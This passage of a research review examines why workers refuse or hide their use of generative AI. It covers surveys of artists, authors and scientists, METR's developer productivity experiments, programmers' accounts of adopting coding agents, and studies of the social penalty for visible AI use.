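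The researchers found little opposition to AI itself, although people reported these drawbacks whether they used it for routine help or ran agents. One architect complained that AI took away the fun parts and made him a "prompt monkey", but he was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" for building prototypes. After a year, the company had missed its target of having half its engineers adopt AI. Alami and colleagues attribute low use mainly to clients' restrictions, tasks the tools did not suit and the demands of ordinary work.

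The study may have missed some opponents. The director of the company's AI programme recruited the volunteers, knew who they were and was one of the 21 participants, so a committed opponent had little reason to volunteer. The study is therefore good evidence that people can experience these drawbacks without opposing AI, but weaker evidence of how much opposition there was within the company.

The Danish engineers and some of the American scientists feared losing their skills, but the engineers used AI and those scientists refused it. One likely reason is that academics have more freedom to choose their tools. The Danish company did not require staff to use AI, but it had them assess their use on a five-level scale and wanted them to move up it. The engineers protected their skills in other ways, such as setting aside time to code by hand.

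### Jobs, pay and the training of juniors

Fear of losing work varies greatly between professions. The university teachers in Shata's survey ranked it last among their concerns. Visual artists are much more worried. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026, and asked those recruited online for proof of their profession, such as a portfolio. About 80% believed they were competing with generative AI. Three-quarters said it had made their jobs or client base less secure, and 54% said it had reduced their income. A third said they now had less time to finish a task.

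Novelists are also losing income, partly through their other work. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39% of 258 published novelists surveyed in early 2025 said AI had already reduced their income, and 51% thought it likely to replace them entirely. Clementine Collett, who ran the study, noted that most authors cannot live on novels and depend on jobs such as copywriting and translation, which AI is taking over. AI can therefore make it harder to be a novelist even if readers don't want AI-written novels.

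In other surveys, fear of losing work was much more common than confirmed loss. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors, collected at the end of 2024. Seventy per cent thought it at least possible that AI would replace or greatly reduce some of their current paid work, but only 7% were certain that they had already lost opportunities to it. Another 18% thought they might have. Authors rarely learn why they weren't offered a commission, so the true figure could be well above 7%.

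Fear for jobs explains public opposition to AI and demands for contract terms better than it explains why individuals choose not to use AI themselves. An illustrator who refuses to use it won't change the price of illustration, and she may lose commissions to someone faster. There are exceptions, because refusing can attract customers. One comics artist told Jiang and colleagues that many clients came to them partly because they did not use generative AI.

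There is less evidence on juniors. An illustrator in the same survey had watched younger artists give up because they saw no future in art. Scientists raised the loss of programming ability across their field in two of 210 answers, one of which singled out graduate students. Yet student research assistants, who had the most left to learn, used AI coding tools more than any other group in the survey of scientists.

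### Training without consent, and other harms

Of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 85% never used generative AI in their work and 92% strongly disliked it. Some had been early users. One illustrator experimented with the image generators NightCafe and Midjourney while they were still in testing, but stopped after learning that the companies had used artists' work without permission. This case runs counter to the usual assumption in acceptance models that familiarity helps adoption.

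These percentages probably overstate opposition among artists in general. The first author, a professional illustrator, recruited most participants through contacts on social media, and nobody was paid for answering. Jiang and colleagues also presented the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which they acknowledge may have attracted people with strong grievances. Opinion was more mixed in a survey of about 250 artists reported in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), where 61% saw AI models as a threat to art workers, but 46% also saw AI art models as a positive development for art. Agreement was strongest on disclosure, with 81% wanting the makers of models to reveal in detail which images they had trained them on.

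Liang and colleagues found that 79% of the Australian authors would refuse to let anyone train AI on their existing works, with or without compensation, and 77% said the same of future works. The researchers argue that if the objection were purely commercial, it would have weakened for older works or higher payments, and it did not. Of the minority who would agree, about three-quarters wanted money, and roughly half of those would have accepted less than 1,000 dollars per work.

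British authors seem more open to a deal. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports on a survey by ALCS, a society that collects royalties for writers. Authors were not necessarily against AI training if they had given permission (91%), received fair pay (96%) and got credit (87%), and about 81% would welcome a collective licence. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because the Australians said whether they would agree, while the British authors said which conditions mattered to them. A writer may want to be asked so that she can refuse. ALCS also has an interest in licensing, and the Australian Society of Authors, which supported the other survey, has an interest in protecting its members' rights.

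Workers can withhold their own work from AI training and still use AI. A third of the British novelists used it in their writing process, mainly to look things up, while 93% said they would probably or definitely opt out of having AI trained on their books. At least 26% must therefore have used AI while intending to opt out of training. Academics make a similar distinction. In a survey of more than 850 academic book authors, reported in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025), concern about unlicensed training was widespread, but most respondents did not oppose generative AI itself.

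Workers also have ethical objections besides consent. Among the 45 scientists who gave ethical reasons for avoiding AI, 25 mentioned the environment and 24 the conduct of AI companies, which for some included copyright. A primary school teacher told Dangol and colleagues that she had cut back after reading how much water AI uses. A science teacher in the same district, perhaps the most outspoken critic of AI in the school, also objected on environmental grounds and had warned colleagues about the water needed to cool the servers. The science teacher still reported using AI about once a week.

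### Staying answerable for the output

A lawyer interviewed for Fortune's *Why are workers resisting AI* (2026) had tried AI for legal research and found that even products built for lawyers made things up. She worried that judges would sanction lawyers who cited false cases. The lawyer who signs a document is responsible to the court for its contents, even if AI drafted it. A tool that is right 95% of the time may be good enough for writing a party invitation, but a lawyer who uses it still has to look up every case.

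The Danish company sells software for public health and tax administration, where customers and auditors expect it to account for its work. One engineer told Alami and colleagues that things would go much faster "if we weren't responsible for the code it produced". A senior manager pointed out that if an AI turns a customer's requirements into a feature and nobody can explain to an auditor how it did so, the company is at risk even if the feature works.

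Unclear rules make people even more cautious. The Danish company had no complete AI policy at the time of the interviews, and a project manager had heard colleagues say they did nothing because they did not know what they were allowed to do. In the US school district, a teacher who used AI to help with grading had to remove pupils' names and personal details first, and sometimes decided it was simpler to grade the work himself. In both places, people held back because of what they might be blamed for, even when they had no complaint about the output.

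### How much refusal is habit or unfamiliarity?

One teacher in the district, who also makes training videos for colleagues, thought people avoid AI mainly because they do not understand it. If that is right, most refusal should disappear once people have a good course and a little time to learn.

Some evidence supports this view. "Not ready, not now" was one of the five themes in Shata's survey. Among her non-users, general comfort with technology predicted the intention to start using AI, while concern about AI narrowly missed statistical significance. Together the two explained only about 17% of the variation in intention. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), 38 people who used no generative AI for software work gave their reasons. The most common was a lack of skills or time, at about 23% (roughly nine people). Another 10% (roughly four people)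 were unaware of the tools or what they could do with them.

However, only 19 of the 210 scientists mentioned being unfamiliar with the tools, and nine said that learning would take too long. Far more gave reasons that a course would not address, such as ethics or the wish to write their own code. A further 42 said that they didn't need AI, often because their programs were short or rarely changed, and they may be right. The survey may understate unfamiliarity, though, because O'Brien and colleagues recruited partly through groups for scientific programmers, who were likely to have heard of the tools.

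Authors do not seem to refuse AI out of ignorance either. In the Australian survey, 73% reported at least a moderate understanding of how companies train AI on published works, yet 82% had not used AI professionally.

*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian study, makes the clearest attempt to separate non-users who lack knowledge or skill from those who choose not to use chatbots. It covers the general population, so it is only a rough guide to skilled workers. Of 373 people who did not use chatbots, 40.5% did not know that they existed or could not use them, and 59.5% preferred not to use them or saw no use for them. When asked what would help them start, 70% of the first group wanted support in understanding and using chatbots, while 32% of the second group said they had no interest in using them in the future.

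Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for a minority of non-use in these surveys, and probably a smaller one among people who have followed the arguments in their own field. Few people like to tell a researcher that they never got round to trying AI, so some must give a better-sounding reason when the real one is habit. A considered reason can also be out of date. A scientist who gave up on ChatGPT in 2023 because it invented functions had a good reason at the time, but may not have checked since.

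### What could remove each objection

The objections differ in what would have to change for a reasonable person to drop them. The last column of the table matters most for what follows, because generative AI has improved quickly.

| Objection | What could remove it | Expected effect of a more capable tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output is poor or slow to check | Fewer errors, or errors that are easier to find | Weakens the objection |
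| Loss of skill and satisfaction | Keeping the valued tasks, or finding value in others | May strengthen it, as the tool takes over more |
| Threat to jobs, pay and juniors | Guarantees, new demand, protected training posts | Often strengthens it |
| Training without consent | Permission, payment and credit, or a model trained only on licensed work | None, if the maker trains it in the same way |
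| Environmental harm | Lower use of energy and water | Depends on what the tool consumes |
| Professional answerability | Clear rules, shared liability, output that people can trace and verify | Weakens it in part |
| Unfamiliarity or lack of time | Training and time to practise | Weakens it if the tool is also easier to use |

Some remedies for workers' objections to generative AI would satisfy only some of those who refuse it. An illustrator who objects that companies used artists' work without permission may accept a generator trained on licensed pictures, but one who thinks machines should not make pictures will not. Answering one objection can also strengthen another. A coding agent that makes fewer mistakes gives programmers one less reason to refuse it, but also gives employers a reason to hire fewer programmers.

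Researchers can test this classification in later studies if they record workers' opinions of the tools as well as their use. If it is right, complaints about quality should fall first, and most sharply among people who have tried the newer tools. Objections about training data should stay about as common until companies change how they obtain the data. Fear of job loss should rise in the occupations where the tools improve most.

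Use alone would be a poor test of the classification, because reluctant users keep their objections. The classification would be in doubt if artists stopped objecting to unlicensed training merely because the pictures got better. That would suggest that consent had never been their main concern, or that people abandon a principle once keeping it requires sacrifice.

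## Better tools and personal trial: how programmers' doubts about quality gave way

Of the five reasons for refusing generative AI, poor output is the one that better tools can most directly fix. Programming is the best occupation for checking whether they did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, timed programmers with and without AI in early 2025 and again from that August. Several prominent doubters have also described how they came to use coding agents every day.

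### The 2025 experiment

In early 2025, an experienced programmer who thought AI would slow her down may well have been right, at least about code she knew well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

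Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast even larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

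The developers had much the same difficulties that sceptics complained of. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all of it and started again by hand. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay so that older data would still work. AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well. It could help a lot with unfamiliar tasks. One developer who was writing Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of the code) for the first time thought AI had saved three hours. Becker and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to establish how much each factor mattered.

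Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, suggested that the developers in the study were still on a steep learning curve. One of the study's authors replied that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire. It is hard to tell from the data whether this is right. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours with Cursor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. Then a second developer said he had misreported his experience and had actually used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including him reduced the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

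### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they were not relying on them.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
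| Start | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 57 (10 returning, 47 new) |
| Tasks | 246 | over 800 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
| Time taken with AI | 19% longer | 18% shorter (returning), 4% shorter (new) |
| Confidence interval | 2% to 39% longer | 38% shorter to 9% longer (returning), 15% shorter to 9% longer (new) |

Both new estimates favour AI, but both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with AI making no difference. Some people nevertheless announced that METR had found an 18% productivity gain, a figure that comes from ten developers. Bowley (2026) set out to correct that claim in *METR's developer productivity research*. The new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including small or recently started ones, where the first experiment suggested that AI should help more. Their estimated gain was smaller than 18%, but with intervals this wide,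 the difference could easily be chance.

METR (2026) distrusted the data mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

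Holding back the tasks that AI speeds up makes it look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. If she submits all ten, AI saves 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If she holds back three of the four that AI speeds up, it saves 1 hour out of 14, or 7%. The blogger TFD's (2026) reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports this reasoning. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

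Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others could not say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. This could bias the estimate in either direction, depending on whether they counted the waiting time. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

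The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour could also explain why developers were reluctant to code by hand, even if AI had not improved. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks the main reason was that developers expected more from AI, and that the lower pay contributed. In line with this, one developer from the first experiment was torn about the second, wanting to help but also really liking to use AI. However, the pay and the tools both changed between the two experiments, so their effects cannot be separated with these data. METR could have separated them by offering some developers $150 and others $50 at the same time.

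### What METR has published since

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) next surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, about AI's effect on their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected such a gap because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

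The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This suggests many would not willingly stop using the tools, but the figure is rough because nobody had to pay anything and METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate each person's salary from their employer and location. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

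Respondents may also have exaggerated. Seven claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect published work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may do different work, but METR leans towards thinking that its staff were more realistic because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025.

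METR's latest experiment, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of finding people who will work without AI. Every participant had eight hours for the same task, making a script for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot is evidence that a newer model helps people more than an older one does. Since everyone used AI, the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with having none.

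### How one sceptic became a daily user

None of these studies followed a doubter through the change. The most detailed account of such a change is *My AI Adoption Journey* (2026) by Mitchell Hashimoto, who co-founded the software company HashiCorp and now develops Ghostty, a terminal program. He divides his experience into six steps, each dealing with a different practical problem.

He began with chatbots while still a "heavy AI skeptic". He gave Gemini a screenshot of a menu in another program and asked it to reproduce the menu in code. The result was so good that Ghostty now includes a lightly modified version. But on other work in existing projects, the answers were often poor, and he spent his time copying code back and forth and correcting mistakes. He now advises programmers to use an agent instead of a chatbot for serious coding.

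Hashimoto's first attempts with an agent, Claude Code, did not impress him either. He had to touch up everything it produced, which took longer than writing the code himself. He then began doing each job twice, first by hand and then by making the agent produce a result of the same quality without seeing his version. He called this "excruciating", but it taught him to give the agent small, clear tasks, to separate planning from execution, and to give it a way to check its own work. He also learned which jobs not to give it. By the end of this stage he felt that using an agent was no slower than working by hand, though not yet any faster, and he was content with that.

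In the third step he looked for time he was not using. He spent the last half-hour of each day, when he was tired, starting agents on research, rough experiments and sorting through bug reports. This gave him a head start in the morning, and he began to feel slightly more productive than before AI. Next, he gave agents the tasks he was almost certain they could do, one at a time, while he worked on something else. He switched off their notifications so they would not interrupt him. At this point he felt he could not go back. He wrote that even if he had been no faster, he liked being able to concentrate on the tasks he loved.

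In February 2026 he was still working on the last two steps, which improve the set-up around the agent. Whenever the agent makes a mistake, he adds an instruction or writes a small tool to prevent it from happening again. He also tries to keep one agent running at all times, but manages this for only 10% to 20% of a normal working day.

Hashimoto's account suggests that some complaints about quality come from the way people use the tool, and that practice can resolve them. But the practice took a lot of time, a high switching cost in Kim and Kankanhalli's terms. Hashimoto controlled his own time, so he could do every job twice, which an employee with a close deadline can't do.

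His feeling of being "no slower" should also be treated with some caution, because METR's developers badly misjudged their own speed. Unlike them, he compared the two methods on the same tasks, but he always did the job by hand first, so he already understood the problem when he gave it to the agent. This would make the agent seem quicker than it would be on a new problem.

### What changed in late 2025

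Domenic Denicola also gave agents a serious trial, but he did not think they made him faster. He maintains jsdom, a program of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser, and was one of the 16 developers in METR's first experiment. On weekends in March and April 2025 he worked on nine tasks with AI and ten without. He expected one of the AI tasks to take 30 minutes and another to take an hour, but each took more than four hours. The agent ignored the project's conventions despite plenty of examples in neighbouring folders, and got stuck on chores such as putting filenames in alphabetical order. Still, Denicola enjoyed trying to make it do all the work, which turned repetitive tasks into a game.

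Denicola did not accept that he had just needed more practice, since he found agents easy to learn. The date may better explain the difference between him and Hashimoto. Anthropic had released Claude Code only as a preview in February 2025, and Denicola abandoned it after a networking problem. He was not opposed to AI, and expected that better models and running several agents at once would eventually make him faster.

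In late 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. In *November Inflection*, Martin Fowler (2026) singled out Opus 4.5, used with Claude Code, as a key moment for AI in programming. Fowler, who has written well-known books on software design, was describing a change in the profession rather than his own conversion. He quoted Willison's explanation that a small improvement had taken the models across an invisible line, after which they could solve many harder coding problems. He also quoted Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming.

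In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated. By February he thought that, with some exceptions, agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In his view, the new models produced better work, kept track of long tasks and persisted when something went wrong.

METR's measurements give a rough idea of how much the models have improved. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. Philipp Dubach cites 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that developers used in the 2025 experiment, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The test tasks are tidier than most real work, so neither figure means that a programmer can hand over any job of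 that length.

Persistence matters because checking AI output takes time. An agent that keeps working until its tests pass leaves fewer errors for the programmer to find. She could therefore be right to reject the tool in the spring and accept it in the winter without changing her standards.

Fowler pointed out that the Christmas break also gave busy programmers a couple of weeks to experiment. Because better tools and free time arrived together, some of what people remember as a sudden change in the tools may have come from trying them properly for the first time.

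In *2026 has been the most pivotal year in my career*, Chris Wellons (2026) describes leaving his employer of nearly two decades, which was years behind in adopting AI. By March he no longer wrote any code himself at his new job, and he considered his views of late 2024 "utterly obsolete". He credits the new models for the change, but his new employer also paid for the tools and encouraged him to use them.

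### How common was the change?

These accounts leave out the people whose trials failed. If 100 doubters tried an agent over the Christmas break, the public might see the same five essays whether five or 60 of them changed their minds.

The accounts are also less independent than they look. Fowler's short piece relies on quotations from Willison and Tornhill, and Willison's blog passed on Karpathy's statement. A reader who follows all these people might count the same few conversions several times. The writers are unusual in that they are well known and have decades of experience, and at least Hashimoto could choose how to spend his days.

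The use of agents nearly doubled between 2025 and April 2026 in Stack Overflow's surveys, which suggests that the change in behaviour went well beyond a few bloggers. The surveys do not show how many of the new users had doubted the tools, or whether a good trial persuaded them. Some must have started because a manager asked them to.

### Evidence that exposure leads to use

A large experiment tested whether exposure to AI makes people use it more, though with scientists rather than programmers. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected 31,020 preprints (papers posted online before a journal has accepted them) from the first half of 2024. They randomly chose about half and emailed their authors a private link to AI-generated comments on the work. The other scientists received nothing.

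Over the next twelve months, the researchers ran the abstracts of the authors' new papers through software that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. They included only authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of AI. The average estimated share was 0.150 among those who had been sent comments and 0.142 among the rest. A single unrequested email therefore raised the share by a little under one percentage point, or about 5% in relative terms, which is statistically significant. The effect was clearest among authors outside English-speaking countries and those earlier in their careers, and was not significant among authors in English-speaking countries.

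The email had much less effect than everything else that happened that year. The authors in this comparison had all scored 0.1 or lower beforehand, so even the group that got no email rose by at least 0.04, five times the difference between the groups. Part of this rise may be an artefact, since people selected for low scores on an imprecise test tend to score higher the next time. But some of it presumably came from colleagues' influence, better models and growing familiarity.

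The average probably understates the effect of reading the comments, because it includes authors who never opened the link. But the control group got no email, so a reminder that AI exists might have worked as well as the comments did. Wang and colleagues think this unlikely, because authors who were sent comments seemed to make more substantive revisions to their papers. The software is also imprecise and can be wrong about the English of non-native speakers. Random assignment should spread such errors evenly across the two groups, but the scores remain an indirect measure of use. The researchers also did not measure opinions of AI.

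### What a successful trial does not settle

A programmer can be satisfied with an agent's code and still object to using agents for other reasons. Hashimoto is still deeply worried that juniors without a strong grasp of the basics will not develop their skills. He accepts that people have reasons other than usefulness to avoid AI, and does not try to change their minds. Wellons likes his new way of working, but a small part of him is sad about what is lost, and he does not know whether anyone will need programmers like him by the end of the decade.

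Even doubts about usefulness have only partly gone away. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise to match. With agents, code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) similarly reports that developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

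The software consultant James Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed*, argues that speed is only one component of productivity, which he defines as the value produced divided by the money spent. By this standard, a programmer who finishes twice as many features is no more productive if nobody needs them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six of the newest models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

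People may also keep a tool that does not make them faster. After METR's first experiment, 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor, although AI had slowed the group down. Some said working with AI took less effort, and Denicola had found it more fun. Becker and colleagues think the developers must have been getting something of value, and that their mistaken belief that AI made them faster is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A programmer may sensibly choose a slower method that leaves her less tired, so her employer can't infer from her choice that she gets more done.

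## The penalty for using AI, and hidden use

A programmer may be satisfied with a coding agent but not want her colleagues to know she uses one. In PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Jessica Reif, a doctoral student at Duke University's business school, says employees at several organisations told her they had no complaint about the output of generative AI but hesitated to use it because of what other people might think. They feared a social evaluation penalty, the lower rating of competence or effort that people receive when others know they use AI.

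Good work is normally evidence of skill and effort, since it is hard to produce without them. AI weakens that evidence because the tool may have done most of the work. Suppose half the applicants for a job are skilled, and that without AI a skilled applicant writes a good report 80% of the time and an unskilled one 20% of the time. An employer who reads a good report can be 80% confident that its author is skilled. If AI raises those rates to 90% and 70%, even a fair employer should be only 56% confident. But she has no reason to go below 50%, her estimate before reading the report, unless she thinks unskilled people are more likely to use AI.

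A worker who expects this judgement can avoid the tool, use it less than she would like, or use it without saying so. If she avoids it, she may still have no objection to the tool itself.

### How observers rate people who use AI

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, tested what workers expect and what observers think in four experiments with 4,439 participants. In one, 497 people said how others would see them if they used either an AI tool or a dashboard at work. Those assigned the AI tool expected others to find them lazier, less diligent and less competent, and they were less willing to tell anyone they used it. In another, about 1,200 people rated employees who had received help from AI, help from another source, or no help. They rated the employees with AI help as the laziest, least diligent and least competent of the three groups,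 so a general tendency to think less of people who get help does not fully explain the penalty.

*Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, an early summary of the project by Reif, Larrick and Soll, also describes a hiring task in which 1,746 participants had a financial incentive to choose well. Participants who did not use AI were less likely to hire candidates who used it. According to the Fuqua School of Business's *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, the bias disappeared among evaluators who used AI frequently. This could mean that experience with AI removes the prejudice, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to be frequent users, and frequent users may also differ from other evaluators in age, occupation or general liking for technology.

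In experiments by Samuel Meyers, Roman Briker and Yochanan Bigman, published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI. They trusted it 68% of the time when the employee had not used AI and 24% of the time when the employee had, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*. Blizovsky (2026), in a Hebrew article titled *Using AI at work harms managers' trust in employees*, describes six studies, one of which produced the 68% figure. Five were games in which participants could gain or lose real money by trusting someone. In the sixth, academic supervisors assessed real work by graduate students.

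The drop of 44 percentage points probably reflects distrust of the report as well as a low opinion of the employee. Supervisors did not base their decision on the report's quality, and anyone who knows that chatbots invent facts has reason to doubt a report she cannot check, even if she respects the person who sent it.

*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating doubts about the person from doubts about the work. Reviewers all saw the same code, and only the description of how an engineer had produced it varied. Those who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. They could read the code themselves, so fear of hidden mistakes is a less convincing explanation. However, the job-applicant example suggests some reduction is reasonable, and 9% is not obviously too much.

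Doctors and nurses were much harsher in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a study at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system. The researchers randomly gave each of 276 practising clinicians one of three descriptions of a doctor treating a patient with diabetes. The doctor used no generative AI, used it to verify a decision, or relied on it as the main decision-making tool.

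| The doctor's use of generative AI | Clinical skill (out of 7) | Overall competence (out of 7) | Patient's experience of care (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main tool for deciding | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

The rating in the bottom row may partly reflect sound professional judgement. A doctor who lets a chatbot lead gives colleagues little evidence of her own skill, and Yang and colleagues point out that starting from the AI's answer can make it harder to consider other diagnoses. The rating in the middle row is harder to defend. Someone who reaches a decision and then checks it with AI shows as much skill as someone who does not check, and more care, yet the clinicians rated the doctor who checked almost a point lower.

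They did this although they saw some value in the technology. On average they rated its usefulness for accurate assessment at 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and rated a version customised for their own institution at 4.96. The experiment did not include a doctor who checked her decision with a colleague or a textbook, so some of the penalty may be for needing to check at all. The sample is also weak, because the invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians in August 2024 and another 123 people started the survey without finishing it. Participants were judging a stranger from a few lines of text. Colleagues who have worked with a doctor for ten years have better evidence of her skill, so her use of AI should change their opinion less.

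Lower ratings may also have practical consequences. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) found that coworkers gave less help to colleagues they saw as dependent on AI. If this is common, a junior employee who relies on a chatbot could lose some of the advice that would have made her less dependent on it.

### What workers do when an evaluator can see

Ratings show that workers have something to fear, but they don't show whether the fear changes how they work. To find out, Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, to label 50 blurred images each. Workers put each image into one of 16 categories, such as cat, boat or chair, and then saw an AI system's answer, which was right 85% of the time. If the answers differed, they could keep their own or switch.

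The job paid $10, and a score from a human resources specialist helped decide which workers would be invited back at double the rate. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told both groups that the specialist had instructions to look for people who would be accurate at the same AI-assisted task.

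Workers whose use of AI was private changed their answers on 30.5% of images, and their final accuracy was 79.1%. Workers whose use was visible changed their answers on 26.2% of images, and their final accuracy was 76.4%. Over 50 images, that is about two fewer changes and slightly more than one extra mistake. Workers with visible use spent longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not get better at spotting the AI's errors. They did about as well as if they had ignored some of its recommendations at random.

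Almog explains the behaviour with a rule. Let *p* be the worker's confidence in her own answer and *κ* the AI's accuracy. If only accuracy counts, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever *p* is below *κ*, which is 0.85 here. If an evaluator also marks her down for switching, she should switch only when *p* is below *κ* − *λ*, where *λ* is the penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers.

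The experiment also gives a rough estimate of *λ*. Almog asked rehired workers to score other workers' profiles, and paid them partly based on their eventual partner's accuracy. Each percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and each percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36. With these weights, *λ* is about 0.36 and the threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.49. A worker who is 60% sure she sees a cat should then ignore an AI that labels it a dog, even though the AI is more likely to be right.

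The workers' expectations were fairly realistic, because their peers did penalise reliance on AI. Almog tried to reassure some workers by telling them that the specialist already knew they had a strong record, but they avoided the AI just as much as the others whose use was visible. Several said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

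Workers seem to have been most afraid of looking unsure of themselves. They could choose one strength for their employer to mention in public feedback. When they thought the feedback would also report their use of AI, the share choosing confidence in their own judgement rose from 11.9% to 25.8%. However, Almog had reminded them that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers, and this reminder may have caused some of the concern.

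This experiment involved real pay and real behaviour, which the studies of ratings mostly lack, but it is only indirect evidence about generative AI in the professions. Labelling images with AI recommendations is very different from drafting a contract or making a diagnosis with a chatbot, and few people tie much of their identity to a half-hour job. Almog argues that the design, if anything, understates the problem, because most employers do not promise to judge people on accuracy alone. The effect could well be larger for a professional with a reputation to protect, but these figures cannot be used to estimate it.

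### Who bears more of the penalty

Studies disagree on whether the penalty varies by sex and age. In the code-review experiment, Acar and colleagues found a more severe penalty for women and for older workers. The Duke researchers found that the bias persisted across gender, age and type of job. These findings could both be true if every group is penalised and some are penalised more, but other studies do not support the idea that some groups are penalised more. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026) found that patients gave lower ratings to family doctors who advertised that they used AI, largely regardless of the doctors' demographics. Almog found no clear differences by gender, ethnicity, education or experience in how workers reacted to visibility, although this concerns the workers' behaviour and not the penalty they received.

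Women may be penalized more for using AI in software engineering because reviewers there already doubt their competence and treat AI use as confirmation. One code-review experiment is not enough to show that women or older workers are penalized more across the professions.

Seniority does not protect people from criticism for using AI. In the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, 95% of the professionals surveyed found a supervisor's message professional when the supervisor had used a little AI, but only 69% to 73% did when the supervisor had used it heavily. Employees often took heavy use as a sign of laziness or lack of care, especially in messages of congratulation or encouragement. Senior people may still find it easier to survive a poor impression because they are not trying to win a first contract. The studies do not compare managers and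 juniors who used AI in the same way, so they cannot show whose reputation suffers more.

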